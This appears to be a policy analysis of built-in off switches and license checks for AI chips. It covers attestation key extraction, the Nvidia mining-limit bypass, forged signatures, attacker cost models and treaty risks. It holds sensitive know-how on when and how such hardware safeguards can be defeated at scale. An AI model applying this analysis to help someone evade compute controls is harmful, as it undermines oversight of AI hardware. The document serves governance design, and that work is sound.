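Attackers have had more success with confidential computing, a set of processor features that protect data while a program is using it and prove that the protection is on, a process called attestation. Petrie and Aarne noted in April 2025 that Nvidia did not claim its version could resist sophisticated physical tampering. That October, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail. Using less than $1,000 of equipment, they extracted the keys that recent Intel and AMD server processors use for attestation. They showed that someone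 with such a key could make Nvidia's protection appear to be on when it was off. A few weeks earlier, another group had published Battering RAM, an attack that used a device costing about $50.

The servers in these experiments had no tamper-responsive enclosure, so the researchers could try repeatedly without losing hardware. The results therefore reveal little about how well a sealed AI chip would resist tampering. They do show that attestation from a machine its owner can open is weak evidence, because one stolen key may let an altered machine pass for an intact one.

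Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining is a closer precedent, since the company built it into its own graphics cards. In February 2021, Nvidia launched the RTX 3060, a gaming card limited to about half speed when mining Ethereum, to discourage miners from buying up cards meant for gamers. A month later, Nvidia accidentally removed the limit in some configurations when it released a test version of its driver, the software that operates the card. In May 2022, developers of mining software released programs that restored full mining speed on most of the restricted cards.

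The limit lasted about 15 months. Its failure is the clearest example of a reusable bypass, one that works on other chips of the same model with little extra effort. A few programmers developed the bypass, and other users simply downloaded it. Nvidia's accidental release also shows a risk for firmware licensing, because any properly signed release that lacks the license check can be used to bypass licensing on every chip that still accepts it.

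Unlike the mining limit, a license check would not have to distinguish mining from other work, so owners could not evade it by disguising what their chips were doing. A tamper response could also make failed attempts to defeat the check expensive. Miners lost nothing when an attempt to defeat the mining limit failed, because the card still worked at half speed.

### What forged signatures would mean

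An attacker who can forge the license authority's signature can issue licenses that the chips will accept. Tamper sensors would not detect this because the attacker doesn't need to open a chip. The attacker could use a stolen private key, or find a weakness in the signature method that reveals the key.

The second possibility became more worrying on December 5, 2026, when the AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased AI models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies explain in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. They do not name the algorithms, and they say there is no immediate threat to the public. The findings do not affect the US government's standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand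 quantum computers.

It is not publicly known whether the weaknesses affect ECDSA, the older and widely used signature method in Petrie's main design. If they do, anyone able to exploit them could sign unlimited licenses for every security block that relies on ECDSA.

A newer algorithm is not necessarily safer. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported in July that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview had helped find an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme built to resist quantum computers. No system in use depended on HAWK. According to *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), the attack recovers the keys to a weaker version of the scheme in a few hours and lets the attacker sign messages of their choice. An attacker would need that ability to forge a license.

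Websites can change their cryptography by updating software. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to move their systems to post-quantum methods by the first half of 2027, instead of several years later. Petrie's blocks could not be updated this way, because their public keys and signature circuits are permanent parts of the chip. The US National Security Agency has warned that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later, as DiMolfetta reports in *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems* (2026). An AI chip with a permanent license check could have this problem. If engineers began designing it in 2027, its signature method might have to remain secure until the late 2030s.

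Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, concludes that being able to change algorithms matters more than trusting any one of them. For an off switch, that ability is also a risk. If the authority could install a new signature method on chips in use, a thief with the authority's update key could install one that accepted the thief's licenses. Petrie makes the keys permanent so that nobody can replace them, by accident or on purpose.

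Petrie's mix of block types would help only if every route data can take through the chip passes through more than one kind of block. Otherwise, an owner could keep to the routes controlled by the broken method. A chip with a single license check in its firmware would have no such protection.

Forged signatures could also make the violation harder to notice. Chips sign their attestation reports too, and if they used the same weak signature method, an owner could forge reports showing that every chip was using genuine licenses.

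### When an attack pays

The value of the penalty depends on how much an attacker risks compared with what a freed chip is worth. Suppose an owner has *N* chips, each worth *V* as it is. Freeing a chip adds *G* to its value, but a fraction *f* of attempts fail and destroy the chip. Developing the method costs *R* and uses up *k* additional chips. The attack pays if:

*N* × [(1 − *f*)*G* − *fV*] > *R* + *kV*

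Suppose an owner has 10,000 chips worth $30,000 each and gains $20,000 for each chip freed. Research costs $20 million and ruins 100 chips, for a total cost of $23 million. Freeing all the chips would bring in $200 million. A failed attempt destroys the chip and forfeits the gain, so each percentage point of failure reduces the return by $5 million. The attack is therefore profitable as long as fewer than about 35% of attempts fail.

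The same research is worth more to an owner with more chips. The last column below assumes that successful research produces a method that fails on 10% of chips, and that the owner gives up if the research is unsuccessful:

| Chips the owner wants to free | Highest failure rate at which the attack pays | Lowest chance of successful research that makes it worth trying |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | None; the attack never pays | None; the attack never pays |
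| 2,000 | 17% | 77% |
| 10,000 | 35% | 15% |
| 100,000 | 40% | 1.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 40% | 0.15% |

Small owners are well deterred in this example because they cannot recover the cost of the research. An owner with a million chips would risk $23 million on about a one-in-650 chance of success. A group that sold its method to other owners could also spread the cost over many chips. If it charged users $1,000 for each of the 140,000 chips that smugglers reportedly brought into China in 2024, it would earn $140 million.

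The owner can also test a finished method on a few chips before using it on the rest. If it works on 30 test chips in a row, the owner can be about 95% confident that it will fail on fewer than 10% of the remaining chips. If it keeps destroying the test chips, the owner can stop. Most of the destruction would therefore happen during research, when the owner in this example loses 100 chips, worth $3 million.

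Inspectors might notice those 100 dead chips, but a large honest owner could lose as many to false triggers. Aarne and Petrie propose that owners send failed devices to a trusted facility for destruction, which would give inspectors a chance to tell the two cases apart.

**Thieves and smugglers.** A stolen chip that cannot get a license is already nearly worthless to the thief, so *V* is close to zero and destroying the chip is hardly a penalty. If a thief has 10,000 chips, each worth $30,000 once unlocked, and the same $20 million research budget, the attack is profitable unless more than 93% of attempts fail. A smuggler who has to buy the chips first has more to lose, but the price of locked chips would probably fall until it reflected the chance of unlocking them.

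The tamper response can still keep thieves from using the chips, but only as often as the attack fails.

**States and other strategic buyers.** A government that believed AI would decide a military contest might value a freed chip far above its market price. At a gain of $200,000 per chip, the attack on 10,000 chips pays even if 85% of attempts fail. The main attacker Petrie considers, a secret project with a $1 billion budget, would also need a motive of this kind, because if it spent the whole budget to free 10,000 chips, it would have to gain at least $100,000 per chip to break even.

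The model leaves out the cost of laboratory work on each chip. If 10% of attempts fail, the owner of 10,000 chips can spend up to $12,700 on each one before the attack stops paying. Weeks of skilled work on each chip would cost more than that, but an attack that needed only new software would cost almost nothing per chip.

### Whether thousands of blocks keep attacks expensive

The most direct reply to the objection is to make successful bypasses rare. Petrie argued in 2024 that the most important attacks to prevent are those that someone could apply cheaply to thousands of chips. The thousands of separate blocks in the 2025 design are meant to make such attacks impractical.

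If the attacker has to defeat each block separately, the defense has a large advantage. Suppose a chip has 10,000 blocks and the attacker succeeds with each one 99.9% of the time, but any failure ruins the chip. The chance of freeing the whole chip is about 1 in 22,000. To bring the failure rate per chip below 35%, the attacker would have to fail on no more than about one block in 23,000.

A flaw shared by all the blocks, such as a design mistake in the circuit that checks the allowance, could cut the failure rate from nearly 100% to nearly zero, and adding more copies of the block would not help.

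Designers can reduce the danger of a shared flaw. Petrie suggests making several physical layouts of the same design and using different kinds of cryptography. Aarne and Petrie suggest publishing the design, paying outsiders who find weaknesses, and giving security researchers randomly selected devices to attack. Honest researchers might then find a flaw before a hostile owner did. But if the flaw was in the hardware, the manufacturer could correct it only in new chips, and publishing it would help owners of old chips defeat the safeguard.

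The blocks therefore protect well against attacks that must be repeated on each chip but only partly against attacks that can be reused across chips, and no test can rule out a flaw that chips share.

### Penalties that can survive a bypass

The other replies rely on a trigger that the bypass has left intact. Each of them works against some attacks and fails against others:

| Response | What must still work | What would defeat it |
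|---|---|---|
| Refusing licenses for the altered chips | The license check on those chips, and inspectors who find the tampering | A bypass of the license check, or forged licenses |
| Refusing licenses for the owner's other chips | The license check on chips the owner has not altered | Freeing all or most of the chips |
| Investigating missing "all OK" signals | Secret keys that the attacker cannot copy | A stolen key that produces false signals |
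| Investigating chips that have gone missing | A register of chips and regular visits | Altering the chips without moving them |
| Cutting the power | Access to the building | A secret or defended data center |

An authority can still punish an owner who has defeated a chip's tamper response if the license check still works. An owner might get through the enclosure without setting off the alarm, perhaps to steal a model's weights, but leave the license check alone. If inspectors later find a hole in the enclosure, the authority can stop the chip by refusing its next license. But the threat of refusal would not deter an owner who opened the enclosure to remove the license check.

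Inspections work better against a slow attack. If a laboratory could defeat the safeguard on 100 chips a day, an owner of 10,000 chips would need 100 days to alter them all. After a week, 7% of the chips would be altered, and inspectors who examined 20 random chips a week would have a 77% chance of picking an altered one on their first visit. By the second visit, the chance of having picked at least one would be about 99%. This assumes that altered chips carry visible marks. If the bypass were software, the owner might install it on all 10,000 chips between two visits, and there might be no marks to find.

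**Stopping the untouched chips.** The authority can raise the stakes by refusing licenses for every chip the owner has. The threat is then much larger than the loss of the altered chips, and it does not matter whether those chips can still be stopped. Suppose an owner has 100,000 chips and a reliable bypass that took the same $23 million to develop. The table uses the same chip values as before and assumes that a refusal lasts for the rest of the chips' lives:

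| Chips freed | Net gain from freeing them | Value of the chips the authority can still stop | Chance of lasting refusal needed to deter the owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $177 million | $2.7 billion | 7% |
| 50,000 | $977 million | $1.5 billion | 65% |
| 60,000 | $1.18 billion | $1.2 billion | 98% |
| 80,000 | $1.58 billion | $600 million | Refusal cannot deter |
| 100,000 | $1.98 billion | None | Refusal cannot deter |

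Fleet-wide refusal is the strongest deterrent against an owner who frees a few chips. Even a 7% chance of losing the other 90,000 would be enough to deter them. For that loss to happen, inspectors must find the tampering and officials must resist pressure to restart the chips, so this penalty is no longer fully automatic.

The deterrent weakens as the owner defeats the safeguard on more chips, and it disappears beyond about 60,000. An owner who starts cheating therefore has a reason to cheat on a large scale. The threat also does little to deter thieves and smugglers, who may have no licensed chips to lose.

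Petrie and Aarne suggest that chips send regular "all OK" signals. If tampering erased the key that signs them, the signals would stop, which would help reveal the tampering even if the circuit that should destroy the chip failed. But an attacker who copies the key first can keep sending signals from another machine, and TEE.fail showed that copying attestation keys can be cheap on hardware without a protective enclosure. A smuggled chip may never have sent a signal, so the lack of one would not reveal tampering.

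Records kept outside the chip are harder for a bypass to affect. Aarne and Petrie propose tamper-resistant cameras in data centers and a register of which chips each owner should have. They also propose that chips log when they are switched off, so inspectors could ask about any gaps. An owner who altered a chip's firmware might falsify its log, but a camera would still show somebody removing the chip from its rack.

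The register also addresses a problem that Aarne and Petrie call "missing chips". A government might move chips to a secret site and report them lost. Refusing licenses for those chips would reassure other countries that nobody could use them, but only if they trusted that the license check still worked. They would have good reason to doubt it after one bypass became public.

Cutting the power does not depend on any part of the chip, but someone with access to the building must be willing to do it.

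Aarne and Petrie do not expect the automatic penalty to be enough on its own. They write that a system could do without a register only if its devices were perfectly tamper-proof and could block every violation, and nobody was worried about the use of other chips. They think these conditions are very unlikely to all hold when countries first rely on such devices.

### When one side frees all its chips

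Most of these responses would fail against a reusable bypass that frees a whole fleet at once. There would be no chips left to disable, and the work may be finished before the next inspection. Stolen keys could keep the "all OK" signals going, and the chips could stay in their registered building. Other governments could then only cut the power supply, if they could reach it, or turn to penalties such as trade sanctions, which they would have to agree on and impose themselves.

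If one state in a treaty between rivals defeats the disabling mechanism, the mechanism could make matters worse, because it would still restrain the states that had kept their promises. Aarne and Petrie describe a state that secretly finds a flaw and frees a very large number of devices. If changes to the shared rules need every member's signature, that state could refuse to sign and leave the others bound. It might gain a large lead while they searched for their own bypass. Aarne and Petrie warn that even the possibility of this could make such an agreement unacceptable to important states.

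Chips that only report what their owners do would avoid this danger, because they would not stop the other states from abandoning the limits too. Aarne and Petrie therefore think that an agreement based on verification would probably be more stable than one based on built-in rules, as long as verification was enough to control the risks. They make an exception for a case in which breaking the rules for only a few hours could cause a catastrophe or give one side a decisive advantage, because retaliation would come too late. They did not find that case particularly plausible in 2025.

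A treaty with off switches could include an emergency release. If inspectors confirmed that one member had defeated the off switches on its chips, the remaining members could license their own chips without that member's signature. They could then restore the balance within days instead of searching for a flaw in the switches. But the inspectors would first have to detect the breach, and a state that wanted to escape the limits would have a reason to allege a false one.
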